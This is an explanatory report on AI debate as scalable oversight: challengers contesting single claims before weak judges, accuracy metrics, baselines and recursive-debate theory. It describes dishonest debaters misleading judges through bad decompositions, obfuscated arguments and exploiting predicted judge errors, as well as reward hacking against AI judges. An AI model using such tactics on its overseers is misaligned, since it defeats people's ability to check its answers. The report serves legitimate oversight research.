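# Debate before a weak judge: letting a challenger contest individual claims

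## What it means to contest a single claim before a weak judge

In AI safety research, debate is a procedure in which two AI models argue about a question before a judge who is less capable or less informed than they are. The judge can be a person or a smaller model. Researchers use the judge's decision to evaluate or train the debating models. Debate is part of scalable oversight, the search for ways for people to supervise AI systems on work that people cannot check directly.

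One proposed way to reduce a weak judge's mistakes is to have an opponent pick a single statement from a long answer and ask the judge to rule only on that statement. Whether this helps depends on what the ruling implies about the whole answer.

### The debate game

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) starts from the limits of human feedback. People can demonstrate some tasks to a system, and they can judge others that they cannot perform, such as a robot's backflip. In still other tasks, a human rater cannot judge even a fully explained answer, because its flaw is too subtle to notice. A second model could point out the flaw, but the rater may find that objection just as hard to judge, and the objection may itself be flawed. In debate, the models therefore keep objecting to each other until they reach something the judge can decide.

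In the simplest version, two models each answer a question, then take turns making short statements. A human judge reads the exchange and picks one winner, following an instruction such as to favour whoever said the most useful true thing. Irving and colleagues illustrate the game with a question about where to go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge might have felt wrongly sure after any of these statements, so the debate continues, however confident the judge is, until one debater sees no further statement that would change the judge's mind.

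Debate depends on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which Irving and colleagues treat as an empirical question whose answer could vary by setting. Under their rules, a debater needs to expose a flaw in only one of the opponent's arguments, however many there are, whereas competitive debaters lose credit for every argument they leave unanswered. Human judges may resist this rule. If Bob makes one emotionally convincing point and one weak one, and Alice refutes the weak one, the judge may still believe the convincing one.

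The 2018 game is symmetrical, but much of the later work gives the two models different jobs. A proposer gives an answer and defends it. A challenger, which many papers call the critic, examines the answer and may contest a claim in it. The challenger's stance is whether it agrees or disagrees with the answer. The rules either fix the stance in advance or let the challenger choose it. The judge's decision on the whole answer is the verdict, and a decision on one contested claim is a ruling.

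To find out whether the opponent adds anything, researchers compare debate with consultancy, in which one model argues for an answer and nobody opposes it. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, let the judge question the consultant, and assigned the consultant the right answer half of the time and the wrong one the other half. This imitates a bad case of human feedback, where raters cannot tell right from wrong, but they concede that it probably also makes consultancy an easy baseline to beat. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, mainly used open consultancy as their baseline, in which the model chooses its own answer, so that debate could not win merely because a consultant had to defend an answer it would not endorse. Debate can also be compared with the judge answering alone,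 and beating consultancy means little if debate does not beat the unaided judge too.

### What the judge lacks

A judge can be weaker than the debaters in two ways. In an information gap, the debaters have seen something the judge has not, typically a long text. In a capability gap, everyone sees the same material, but the debaters reason about it better.

Debate experiments began with an information gap because most AI systems in 2018 were weaker than people, so nobody could easily arrange a debate between models that outclassed their human judge. Irving and colleagues therefore gave the debaters more information than the judge, rather than better reasoning. In their one experiment, two debaters saw an image of a handwritten digit and revealed six of its pixels, one at a time, to an image classifier that served as the judge. Given six random pixels, the classifier named the digit correctly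 59.4% of the time. When an honest and a lying debater each committed to a label and then chose the pixels, it picked the honest debater's label 88.9% of the time. The debaters could choose misleading pixels but could not lie about them. Later experiments with texts kept a similar safeguard. In the reading tasks that Kenton and colleagues used, a tool checks that any passage the debaters cite appears in the article.

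That safeguard is part of why results from an information gap do not carry over easily to a capability gap. A debater can win across an information gap by quoting a decisive passage that the judge only has to read, but across a capability gap the debater can offer only reasoning, which the judge must be able to follow. Elasky and colleagues studied a capability gap. Their judges saw both the problem and the proposed solution, and had to work out whether the solution was right. Kenton and colleagues expect the lasting difference between people and superhuman systems to include mathematical and logical reasoning as well as factual knowledge, so experiments with a capability gap come closer to the situation of people judging superhuman systems.

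They remain an approximation. Researchers usually create the gap by pairing a large current model with a smaller one, which may not make it large enough. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), the gap was narrow for the proprietary models, which may partly explain the mixed results with model judges. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) also notes that its judge and the model under training had similar architectures and training data, so a person overseeing a superhuman system might fail in ways that such a pair would not.

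### Three designs, one sum

Suppose the question is how many whole numbers from 1 to 100 are divisible by 3 or by 5. The proposer answers 46, and supports the answer with four claims:

1. 33 of the numbers are divisible by 3.
2. 20 of them are divisible by 5.
3. 7 of them are divisible by both.
4. The numbers divisible by both appear in both counts, so the total is 33 + 20 − 7 = 46.

Claim 3 is false. Six numbers are divisible by both (15, 30, 45, 60, 75 and 90), so the correct answer is 47. The judge in this example can follow each line but would not have caught the error without help.

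In the whole-debate design, used in the 2018 game, the proposer and the challenger argue and the judge reads everything before giving one verdict. The challenger may well list the six multiples of 15, but nothing keeps the judge focused on that list. The proposer can reply with a fluent explanation of why one has to subtract the overlap, which is true but beside the point, and the judge may side with the proposer because the explanation sounds better. *Writeup*, an account by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues of work at OpenAI in late 2019, describes this happening in debates between people about tricky physics questions. The dishonest debater ignored requests to focus on one part of the argument, or pretended not to understand them, and the judge struggled to keep track of which objections had been answered.

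In the single-claim design, the challenger names claim 3, and the judge rules only on whether there are seven numbers up to 100 that 3 and 5 both divide. By rule, the answer fails if the judge finds the claim false, and stands if the judge upholds it or the challenger contests nothing. In an early version of their post *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky and colleagues express the hope that the critic turns a large problem into a smaller one, and that the judge can falsify a local claim as a proxy for the global one.

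Several protocols let a challenger contest a single claim. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) describes an exact version from earlier theoretical work, in which one debater writes out a computation step by step and the other may halt it at any step. The verifier checks only the step where the computation halted, or accepts the final output if nobody halts it. Longer arguments need to be narrowed repeatedly. Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, use as a baseline a debate in which a prover splits a claim into subclaims, a challenger attacks one, and the prover splits that one in turn. This repeats until a model acting as an oracle rules on the last and simplest piece. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026), the challenger picks each sub-problem at random, with set probabilities, and a human judges only the last one. By the end of 2019, Barnes and colleagues had moved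 to a looser version, in which the judge looked mostly at the final round and consulted earlier rounds for context. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes a related cooperative method, in which two models work through their disagreement in steps and the judge checks what they arrive at.

The rule-then-contest design reverses the order. Suppose the judge first rules on all four claims and marks them all true. The challenger sees these rulings, contests the one on claim 3 and lists the six multiples, and the judge decides that claim again. The challenger is looking for the judge's mistakes, which may differ from the proposer's. If the judge had wrongly marked claim 1 false, a challenger allowed to argue either side could also have contested that ruling and argued that the claim is true. This design gives the judge more work, because it must rule even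 on claims that nobody disputes. Each reconsideration also gives the challenger a chance to persuade the judge to reverse a correct ruling.

No published protocol seems to match the rule-then-contest design exactly. The closest is prover-estimator debate, from *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). One debater, the prover, breaks the problem into subclaims, and the other, the estimator, assigns a probability to each. According to Guan and Hou, the prover then chooses the subclaim on which it believes the estimator is most wrong, and the debate continues there. In both designs, every claim gets a rating before anyone contests one. But in prover-estimator debate, a debater rather than the judge gives the ratings, and the side that made the argument contests them. Evidence about prover-estimator debate therefore applies only indirectly to the rule-then-contest design.

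### What has to hold

When an answer is wrong, contesting one claim leads to the right verdict if four conditions hold together:

1. The answer splits into claims that the judge can check.
2. The challenger finds the false one.
3. The judge rules correctly on it.
4. The ruling implies the right verdict on the whole answer.

The sum above splits easily into separate claims, but not every argument does, and a dishonest proposer can influence how an argument is split. Barnes and colleagues found that the dishonest side often broke the problem down in the wrong way and then made claims that were individually true. For example, a proposer might correctly count 33 multiples of 3 and 20 multiples of 5, then announce a total of 53. The error is in the step that combines the counts, so the challenger must be able to contest that step too. The rules that Barnes and colleagues settled on therefore allow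 objections to the overall structure of an argument as well as to particular claims.

The challenger can easily find the false claim in four lines of arithmetic. In a long argument, the challenger may know that something is wrong but be unable to say where, and under the same rules an argument counts as correct if nobody can show a flaw in it. Arguments that exploit this are called obfuscated arguments.

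Even a narrow question can lead to a wrong ruling. *Limited verification can hurt debate oversight* describes an experiment in which the judge had not read the description of a fictional world, but could ask a model that had read it a few yes-or-no questions about the debaters' claims. In one case the judge asked whether the text stated that the Directorate had paid a penalty "without dispute". The text recorded the payment but did not mention whether there was a dispute, so the checking model should have replied that the text did not address the point. Instead it replied "no", which counted against an honest debater whose statement was substantially true. The checking model was no weaker than the debaters, so a weaker judge could hardly count on doing better.

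The last condition is the easiest to overlook. In the same experiment, judges sometimes picked a true but irrelevant statement by the dishonest debater, had it confirmed, and concluded that the dishonest side was right. This error accounted for about 80% of the cases where the smaller judge was right when it couldn't ask questions but wrong when it could. Wrong replies from the checking model were more of a problem for the larger judge.

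Finding a contested claim false can mislead a judge about the final answer as badly as finding one true. Suppose the proposer had also miscounted the multiples of 3 and written 34. The total becomes 34 + 20 − 7 = 47, which is correct. If the challenger contests claim 3, the judge can rightly rule it false, and the rule will then reject a correct answer. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* describes this problem in practice. Its judge had to decide whether the final answer was correct, so finding a flaw in the reasoning was not enough, and the judge might have to derive the answer independently, which a weak judge cannot do. One false step would be enough to decide the verdict if the judge were ruling on whether the reasoning was sound. Designers of a protocol have to choose which of these questions the judge answers, and for many real tasks people care about the final answer.

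All four conditions must hold at once. If each held 90% of the time, independently of the others, all four would hold about 66% of the time. Even when a judge is right about 90% of single claims, the procedure's verdicts can therefore be considerably less accurate, so the accuracy of rulings and the accuracy of verdicts must be measured separately.

### Evaluating an answer, or training a model

Debate can be used to evaluate answers, where the goal is correct verdicts, or to train a model, where the verdicts serve as rewards and the resulting model is what matters. Irving and colleagues had training in mind. After training, the model can state its answer without a debate. Arcadia Alignment's *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* makes the same distinction. Its final measure is the proposer's accuracy after training, and the judge's accuracy does not necessarily matter in itself.

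Either kind of success can occur without the other. A judge who rejects half of all correct answers is a poor evaluator, but if the same judge rejects nine in ten wrong answers, correct answers still earn more reward on average, and training can still push the proposer towards them. Elasky and colleagues point out that accepting a wrong answer teaches a model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, while rejecting a right one only withholds a reward.

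A judge may do well on the arguments that today's models produce but badly once models have been trained to persuade that judge. Arcadia Alignment worries that on questions that are hard to verify, models will become compelling faster than they become accurate. Most experiments so far, including those by Kenton and colleagues, test debaters without this training and treat the judge's accuracy as a proxy for how useful the reward would be in training.

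## How judge accuracy and protocol accuracy are measured

Debate experiments use "accuracy" for three different quantities. Judge accuracy is the share of the judge's decisions, whether verdicts or rulings, that are correct. Protocol accuracy is the share of questions on which the procedure ends with the correct verdict. It depends on the judge, the claim the challenger picks, and the rule that turns a ruling into a verdict. Proposer accuracy is the share of the proposer's answers that are correct, whether or not the judge accepts them.

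A false rejection is a verdict against a correct answer. A correct ruling can cause one, as with the two miscounts in the earlier sum. A false acceptance is a verdict in favour of a wrong answer. The false rejection rate is the share of correct answers that fail, and the false acceptance rate is the share of wrong answers that pass.

"Protocol accuracy" is a nonstandard working term in this report, and papers also use the other terms differently. Kenton and colleagues report judge accuracy on questions with two possible answers. Their judge decides the whole question, so its accuracy is also the protocol accuracy. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, "accuracy" means the proposer's accuracy, and the judge has a separate measure. Elasky and colleagues score the judge's verdicts, the critic's stance and the proposer's answers separately.

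### When a judge accepts too readily

Raw accuracy, the share of verdicts that are correct, can rise while the judge gets worse at telling correct answers from wrong ones. The table below shows an invented example in which a proposer gives 100 answers, 70 of them correct. The judge first sees each answer alone, then sees it with an argument from a consultant who defends it. The argument makes the judge more likely to accept any answer, correct or not.

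| | Answer alone | Answer with a one-sided argument |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers accepted | 50 of 70 | 66 of 70 |
| Wrong answers rejected | 20 of 30 | 6 of 30 |
| Accuracy | 70% | 72% |
| Macro-F1 | 0.670 | 0.563 |
| Balanced accuracy | 69% | 57% |

Accuracy rises by two points because most of the answers are correct, so a judge who accepts more of them is right more often. But the judge now accepts 24 of the 30 wrong answers, up from 10.

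Macro-F1 falls, because it gives the two kinds of answer equal weight. It is the average of two F1 scores, one for correct answers and one for wrong answers. Each F1 score combines precision (how many of the judge's verdicts of that kind are right) with recall (how many of the answers of that kind the judge recognises). With two kinds of verdict, the formula is simple: double the number of right verdicts of that kind, then divide by the same doubled number plus all the judge's errors. In the first column the judge makes 30 errors, 10 false acceptances and 20 false rejections:

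- F1 for correct answers = (2 × 50) / (2 × 50 + 30) = 0.769
- F1 for wrong answers = (2 × 20) / (2 × 20 + 30) = 0.571
- Macro-F1 = (0.769 + 0.571) / 2 = 0.670

In the second column, the judge makes 28 errors. The same steps give 0.825 for correct answers and 0.300 for wrong ones, which average to 0.563.

Elasky and colleagues chose macro-F1 because the share of correct answers differed between their settings and consultancy made judges more inclined to agree with the proposer. One of their judges, Claude Opus 4.5, showed the opposite bias when it saw answers without any argument, rejecting too many correct ones.

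Macro-F1 has its own flaw because a guessing judge's score depends on how often it accepts answers. If half of the answers are correct, a judge that accepts 50% of them at random scores about 0.50, while one that accepts 90% at random scores about 0.40. Neither judge can distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones, so a protocol could appear to gain 0.10 merely by making a guessing judge accept and reject equally often.

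In *Balanced Accuracy*, Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) point out that macro-F1 also changes with the share of correct answers in the test set, even if the judge's acceptance rates for correct and wrong answers stay the same. They recommend balanced accuracy, the average of the share of correct answers accepted and the share of wrong answers rejected. A judge that accepts answers at random scores 50% on average, however often it accepts.

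These measures can rank judges differently. In one case Collot and colleagues describe, 8.3% of 1,000 model responses were violations. One judge caught 76% of the violations and cleared 85% of the other responses, while a second caught 57% and cleared 92%. The second judge had higher accuracy (90% against 85%) and macro-F1 (0.71 against 0.68), but the first had higher balanced accuracy (81% against 75%).

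Which judge to prefer depends on the purpose. Collot and colleagues want to compare models, and they derive their recommendation from Youden's J. For a judge of answers, J is the share of correct answers the judge accepts minus the share of wrong answers it accepts. Balanced accuracy is (J + 1) / 2, so the two measures always rank judges in the same order.

J is also the factor by which a judge shrinks the real accuracy gap between two models. Suppose one proposer is right 60% of the time and another 70%. A judge who accepts 80% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones has a J of 0.5. This judge accepts 60% of the first proposer's answers and 65% of the second's, so the measured gap is five points instead of ten.

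J also matters for training because, if every accepted answer earns one point of reward, J is the average extra reward for a correct answer over a wrong one. In the invented table, the consultant's argument lowers J from 0.38 to 0.14, which removes more than half of the incentive to answer correctly, even though accuracy rises.

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* uses another summary of the same four counts, the Matthews correlation coefficient. If A is the number of correct answers accepted, R the number of wrong answers rejected, a the number of false acceptances and r the number of false rejections, the coefficient is

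(A × R − a × r) / √[(A + a)(A + r)(R + a)(R + r)].

The coefficient is 1 for a perfect judge and about 0 for a judge who guesses. It falls when a proposer wins with wrong answers or a critic gets correct answers rejected, and it depends less than accuracy does on the share of correct answers. The paper treats a decline in the coefficient during training as the sign of reward hacking, in which a model earns reward by exploiting the judge's errors. Reward could not serve as that sign because, in the baseline without a critic, it kept rising while the proposer's accuracy fell.

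### What each baseline isolates

Elasky and colleagues arrange their baselines as a ladder, in which each step adds one ingredient.

At the lowest step, the judge solves the task itself. This shows how hard the task is for the judge, but the resulting accuracy is not always comparable with the accuracy of verdicts. On ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles in which the solver must infer a rule and produce an exact grid, Gemini 3 Flash solved 12.5% of the problems alone, whereas random guessing about whether someone else's grid is right would be correct about half the time.

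The comparison is fairer in the experiments of Kenton and colleagues, because their judge chooses between the same two answers with or without a debate. For reading tasks, they tested direct answering both without and with the article. The first condition measured what the judge already knew or could guess, and the second measured how well it could do when it read the evidence itself.

At the next step, the judge sees the proposer's answer without any argument for it. Elasky and colleagues call this openings-only consultancy and consider it the closest match to the ordinary practice of using a model to score answers. They also use it to test whether the challenger could help the judge. They score the challenger's decision to agree or disagree as if it were a verdict, then subtract the judge's macro-F1 on the answer alone from the challenger's. If the difference is zero or negative, the judge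 would gain nothing by copying the challenger.

Full consultancy adds the proposer's defence of its answer, so the change from the previous step is the effect of one-sided advocacy. Debate then adds an opponent, which also adds computation because a second speaker has to examine the problem. To check whether the extra computation explained debate's advantage, Elasky and colleagues gave the judge two independent consultants on the coding tasks. According to *Confirmation bias* (2025), the strongest baseline that Arnesen, Rein and Michael tried when they trained models to debate also used two consultants.

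Michael and colleagues introduced the consultancy baseline in 2023. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) observes that a person who questions one model and then decides whether to accept its answer is in the same position as the judge in a consultancy. But a person using a good model gets wrong answers less often than the judge, who gets one half of the time when researchers assign the consultant's side.

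The consultancy baseline can also get worse as models improve. *Confirmation bias* reports that in experiments by Khan and colleagues, judges agreed more often with stronger consultants and became less accurate as a result. If the gap between debate and consultancy widens with stronger models, part of the reason may be that consultancy has become less accurate.

Letting the consultant choose its answer removes the artificial even split between right and wrong answers, but introduces a selection effect. Kenton and colleagues built their open consultancy by keeping only the runs in which the assigned answer matched the one the model would have chosen. The model chose correctly on 88% of questions in reading tasks, 84% in text tasks without an article and 71% in tasks with images. When it argued for a wrong answer, judges did worse than in ordinary consultancy. Kenton and colleagues suspect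 that questions a strong model gets wrong are harder than average. A difference in false acceptance between the two kinds of consultancy may therefore come from the questions rather than the protocol.

Some experiments use the judge's own earlier opinion as the baseline. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* records which statement each judge believes before and after the exchange, and has about half of the judges start with a false belief about the topic. Averaging the two groups together can hide large changes within each. When Claude Sonnet 4 judged with beliefs set by its instructions, consultancy changed its overall accuracy only from 51.5% to 48%, but accuracy fell from 92% to 75% among judges who started with the true belief and rose from 11% to 21% among those who started with the false one.

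A before-and-after design also needs a control in which judges answer twice with no debate in between. *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (2026) studied models that debated among themselves whether code was correct. Most of their disagreement disappeared on a second evaluation even when no model saw another's arguments. Without that control, an experimenter could have credited the whole change to debate.

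Training experiments need an upper reference as well as a baseline. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* uses a model trained on the true answers as its upper reference, and reports how much of the gap debate closes. The proposer's best accuracy was 72.6% without a critic, 74.7% with one and 77.3% with true answers, so debate closed 2.1 of the 4.7 points, or about 45%. Both figures are correct, but a reader who sees only the 45% could easily imagine a larger improvement.

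### A case against judge accuracy

Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, object to evaluating protocols by judge accuracy, as all these comparisons do, because a judge can be accurate without overseeing anything. They imagine a protocol called OpenTrust, in which a strong model chooses which answer to give and the judge always accepts it. On a sample of school mathematics problems, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the correct answer more than 90% of the time, so the judge would have been right just as often. OpenTrust could therefore easily produce higher accuracy than a debate in which a weak judge weighs the arguments, but it would give the model no incentive to be truthful.

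They also criticize the usual baselines. An unaided judge often has less information than the judge of a debate, so higher accuracy with debate may show only that more information helps. They argue that if debate beats consultancy with assigned sides, this shows only that hearing both sides is better than hearing one side that is wrong half the time.

Their alternative is the agent score difference. It measures how much better a model does by arguing for the true answer than by arguing for the false one. The experimenter runs the protocol twice on each question. In one run the model defends the true answer, and p(true) is the probability that the judge then gives to that answer. In the other run the model defends the false answer, and p(false) is the probability that the judge gives to the false answer. Then

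agent score difference = log p(true) − log p(false).

If the judge believes a truthful model with probability 0.8 and a lying one with probability 0.6, the difference between the natural logs of these probabilities is about 0.29. The probabilities can add up to more than 1 because they come from separate runs, and a gullible judge may believe the model in both. Under OpenTrust, both probabilities are 1, so the difference is 0, as it should be for a protocol that gives honesty no advantage.

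In a debate where two copies of the same model speak simultaneously, both runs give the judge the same transcript. p(false) is then 1 − p(true), so the agent score difference contains the same information as the judge's confidence in the true answer. In consultancy the two transcripts differ, and researchers have to assume how often consultants would lie in order to report judge accuracy. They can calculate the agent score difference without that assumption. This measure also makes the unaided judge a usable baseline, because a model that earns points for agreeing with an unaided judge will argue for whatever the judge already believes.

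Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues ran a small demonstration on 100 school mathematics questions. They had a model write a plausible wrong answer to each and used GPT-4o mini as the judge. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek-V3 argued the two sides, the Claude models with and without a calculator. To avoid infinite values, they used a different scoring formula from the logarithmic one. On that scale, a perfect protocol scores 2, and a protocol under which lying works as well as telling the truth scores 0.

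| Protocol | Agent score difference |
|---|---|
| Debate (four versions) | 1.37 to 1.42 |
| Unaided judge | 1.24 |
| One-sided argument, no questions from the judge | 1.23 |
| Consultancy (four versions) | 0.28 to 0.37 |

Debate ranked first, but it beat the unaided judge by less than 0.2. It beat consultancy by much more, mostly because consultancy fell far below the unaided judge. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues suggest that questioning the consultant made the judge easier to manipulate, since judges who heard a one-sided argument without asking questions did much better. But only the consultant was told that it did not matter whether its arguments were correct, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the questions from the effect of that instruction.

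The measure also depends on models lying well when asked to. If current models lie less effectively than they could, a protocol will seem to favour the truth more than it would against a model that deceived as well as it could. The average result can also look good even when a few lies are very successful, so Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues propose looking at a protocol's worst results in future work.

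If the judge answers only yes or no, and an accepted answer earns one point, the same comparison of truthful and lying models is Youden's J. Like protocol accuracy, J measures the whole procedure, so in a single-claim design neither number shows whether a failure came from the challenger's choice of claim or from the judge's ruling. The experimenter still has to record the two separately.

### Unreadable replies that count as verdicts

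An experimenter's software can make debate appear to have an effect when it has none. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) audited models that act as judges. In one part, two judges of different strength compared pairs of responses from a deliberately tricky test set and discussed for up to three rounds which response was better. When the small model Qwen3-1.7B debated with the much stronger GLM-5.1, accuracy rose by 31.7 percentage points between the first round and the final decision.

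Yang and colleagues do not treat this as evidence that debate helped, because their program recorded a verdict even when it could not find one in the reply. In the first round it recorded a vote for response A, and in later rounds it kept the previous verdict. It saved neither the original replies nor a list of the failures, so nobody can now work out how many of the recorded verdicts were real.

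An invented example shows how such a rule could produce a gain. Suppose a judge picks the better response in 80 of 100 pairs before and after a debate, but the program cannot read 40 of its first replies. The program records "A" for those 40, which is correct about half the time if the better response is equally often A or B. The recorded accuracy in the first round is then 68% (48 of the 60 readable replies and 20 of the other 40). If every later reply is readable, the final accuracy is 80%, and debate seems to have added 12 points even though the judge changed none of its opinions.

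The judges in this audit debated with each other, so the experiment did not test a proposer and a challenger before a weaker judge. But the same fault could affect a single-claim protocol, in which an answer stands unless the judge finds the contested claim false. A program that treated an unreadable ruling as no finding would accept the answer because of a technical failure.

To rule this out, Yang and colleagues ask experimenters to record the raw replies, whether the program could read each one, and the verdict from every round. They also recommend swapping the order of the responses, because even MiniMax-M2.7, one of the better judges, changed 14.7% of its verdicts when the order changed. To avoid a related problem, Elasky and colleagues compare protocols only on questions that gave valid results in all of them.

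### Ten claims and one judge

An invented example shows how much a protocol's accuracy can differ from the judge's accuracy on individual claims. Each answer consists of ten claims. Half of the answers are sound, meaning that all ten claims are true, and the other half are flawed, meaning that exactly one is false. The judge is right about any given claim with probability 0.8, and its errors on different claims are independent.

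| Procedure | Sound answers accepted | Flawed answers rejected | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| The judge rules on all ten claims | 10.7% | 97.3% | 54% |
| The challenger must contest one claim | 80% | 74% | 77% |
| The challenger may agree instead | 98% | 72% | 85% |
| The challenger predicts the judge's mistakes and only wants to win | 10.7% | 97.3% | 54% |

In the first procedure, an answer fails if the judge rejects any of its claims. A sound answer passes only if the judge is right about all ten claims, which has a probability of 0.8¹⁰, or 10.7%. A flawed answer passes only if the judge accepts the nine true claims and the false one, which has a probability of 0.8⁹ × 0.2, or 2.7%. The procedure rejects the other 97.3% of flawed answers because it rejects nearly every answer, including 89.3% of sound ones.

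In the second procedure, the challenger must contest exactly one claim. If the answer is sound, that claim is true, and the judge upholds it 80% of the time. If the answer is flawed, the challenger contests the false claim 90% of the time and a true one otherwise. The judge rejects a false claim 80% of the time and a true one 20% of the time, so the probability that the judge rejects a flawed answer is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2, or 74%.

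The third procedure lets the challenger agree with the answer, which then stands. The challenger agrees with 90% of sound answers and contests a true claim in the other 10%, so sound answers pass with probability 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.8, or 98%. The challenger also agrees with flawed answers when it misses the error. The procedure therefore no longer catches any of those answers by luck, and the share of flawed answers it catches drops to 0.9 × 0.8, or 72%.

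These averages depend on how often the proposer's answers are sound. If 90% were sound, protocol accuracy would be about 79% with a challenger who must object and about 95% with one who may agree. Accepting every answer without reading it would give 90%.

These figures also assume that the judge's errors are independent. When Yang and colleagues had the same small judge vote repeatedly on the same item, its errors were almost perfectly correlated, at 0.94 to 0.97. This result doesn't show whether errors on different claims in one answer are correlated, but a judge that misunderstands a topic could well get several of them wrong. If the judge were always either right about all ten claims or wrong about all ten, 80% of sound answers would survive the first procedure instead of 10.7%.

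In the last procedure the judge is no less accurate than before, but the challenger knows which claims this judge will get wrong. The challenger wins whenever the judge rejects a claim, true or false, so it contests any claim the judge will reject. A sound answer survives only if the judge would have been right about all ten claims, so the results are the same as if the judge had ruled on every one. About 17% of the flawed answers are correctly rejected, but for the wrong reason, because the judge would accept the false claim and reject at least one true claim.

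This judge would be right on 80% of claims drawn at random, whichever procedure came afterwards, but it is right on only 10.7% of the claims that the last challenger contests in sound answers. Because accuracy on claims that a challenger selects can be far below average accuracy, a useful test of the judge has to use claims that a real challenger has picked. If researchers intend to train the challenger to win, they need to repeat the test with the claims it picks after training.

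## Why one contested claim could settle a whole answer, and when it cannot

The judge in the ten-claim example was wrong about one claim in five. Theoretical work on debate instead assumes that the judge is always right about a small enough claim. Under that assumption, there are conditions in which a ruling on one small claim settles an answer that the judge could never check in full. The hardest condition to meet is that the challenger must be able to find the right claim to contest, and much of the theory since 2020 deals with challengers who cannot.

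### Halving a computation

Suppose a proposer says that a computation of 1,024 steps ends in "yes". The judge can check any single step but has no time to check them all. In recursive debate, the two sides shrink their disagreement as follows:

1. The proposer states what the computer's memory contains after step 512.
2. This splits the claim in two: that the first 512 steps lead from the start to that midpoint, and that the other 512 lead from the midpoint to "yes".
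3. The challenger picks the half that it believes is false.
4. The proposer states the midpoint of that half, and the challenger picks again.

After ten rounds one step is left, and the judge checks it.

If the computation actually ends in "no", at least one half must be false whatever midpoint the proposer invents, because if both halves were true, the whole claim would be too. A challenger who picks a false half every time will therefore reach a false step. If the computation ends in "yes" and the proposer reports every midpoint correctly, the challenger can only reach a true step. The judge's ruling on that one step can therefore decide the verdict on the whole answer.

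In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) show that this method needs only a fixed number of human judgments, however long the computation is. Irving and colleagues had already proved in 2018 that debate lets a judge with modest computing power decide every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, even if it takes an extremely long time.

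Debaters can narrow an argument in ordinary language too. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* gives the example of a model that writes a large change to a software project. A second model reviews the change and objects that one function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The first model traces the function step by step, and the reviewer disputes one step, a call to a library. The first model cites the library's documentation, and the reviewer replies that the project runs a different version. A person can check which version the project runs without understanding the rest of the code.

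The proofs make strong assumptions. They treat human judgment as an oracle, a black box whose answer to any question counts as correct, so they do not cover a judge who gets the last small claim wrong. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether their results would hold if the oracle erred on some questions. The 2018 proof also assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power, so the challenger always knows which half is false. A real challenger may not know, and can then lose to a false argument even if the judge makes no mistake.

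### Writing everything out and stopping at one step

Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose doubly-efficient debate, a protocol in which the challenger may halt a written-out computation at any step. The honest debater needs little more computation than the task requires, and the judge needs far less. Even so, the honest debater can win against an opponent with unlimited computing power.

The protocol uses cross-examination, in which one side questions an independent copy of the other that cannot see the rest of the debate. With language models, an experimenter can create such a copy by deleting the earlier messages from the model's input. Lying becomes harder because the copies must give consistent answers without consulting each other.

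Human judgments vary from person to person, so the full version works with probabilities. At every step:

1. The proposer states the probability that the step comes out as "yes", given the earlier steps it depends on.
2. Each debater asks a copy of the other for a random number between 0 and 1. They add the two numbers and keep only the part after the decimal point, so that neither side controls the result.
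3. The step comes out as "yes" if the result is no greater than the stated probability.
4. The challenger accepts the step or stops the debate.

If the challenger never stops the debate, the last step gives the verdict. If the challenger stops it to dispute a step, the judge ignores everything else and samples that step many times, for instance by putting the same question to many raters. The judge then compares the share of "yes" answers with the probability the proposer stated, and rules against the proposer if the two differ by at least 1/(4d), where d depends on how sensitive the argument is to small errors. Otherwise the proposer wins.

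Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with a review of research on whether caffeine helps students learn. The proposer leaves out one study and states a probability of 3/4 that a person would find a clear flaw in that study's methods. The challenger stops the debate, raters look at the study, and the proposer wins if about three quarters of them see the flaw. The raters do not have to read the rest of the review. But the test only compares the proposer's estimate with the raters' opinions. If most raters made the same mistake about the study, a proposer who predicted the mistake would win.

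The test tolerates small errors, which can add up. Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps and succeeds only if every one comes out as "yes". If each step has a true probability of 0.999, the whole argument succeeds about 37% of the time. A proposer who states a probability of 1 for every step is off by only 0.001 each time, yet makes the argument look certain. If the argument needed only a majority of its steps to come out as "yes", the same small errors would make almost no difference.

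The Lipschitz condition measures how sensitive an argument's final probability is to small changes in the oracle's probabilities. An argument has Lipschitz constant K if shifting the oracle's probabilities by at most some small amount always shifts the final probability by less than K times that amount. K must be above 600 for the chain of 1,000 steps, but it is in the low single digits for the majority vote over the same steps.

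The protocol sets d to 150K, rounded up, and the judge takes 192 × d² × log 100 samples. For a fixed K, this number does not grow with the length of the argument, so the judge's work is "constant" in that sense. But even with K = 1, where the tolerance is 1/600, the judge needs about 20 million samples. These constants were chosen for a proof rather than an experiment, and a computer-checked version of the theorem uses different ones. The dependence on K matters more than the constants, because the judge saves work only if K is well below the square root of the number of steps, which is about 32 for the chain above.

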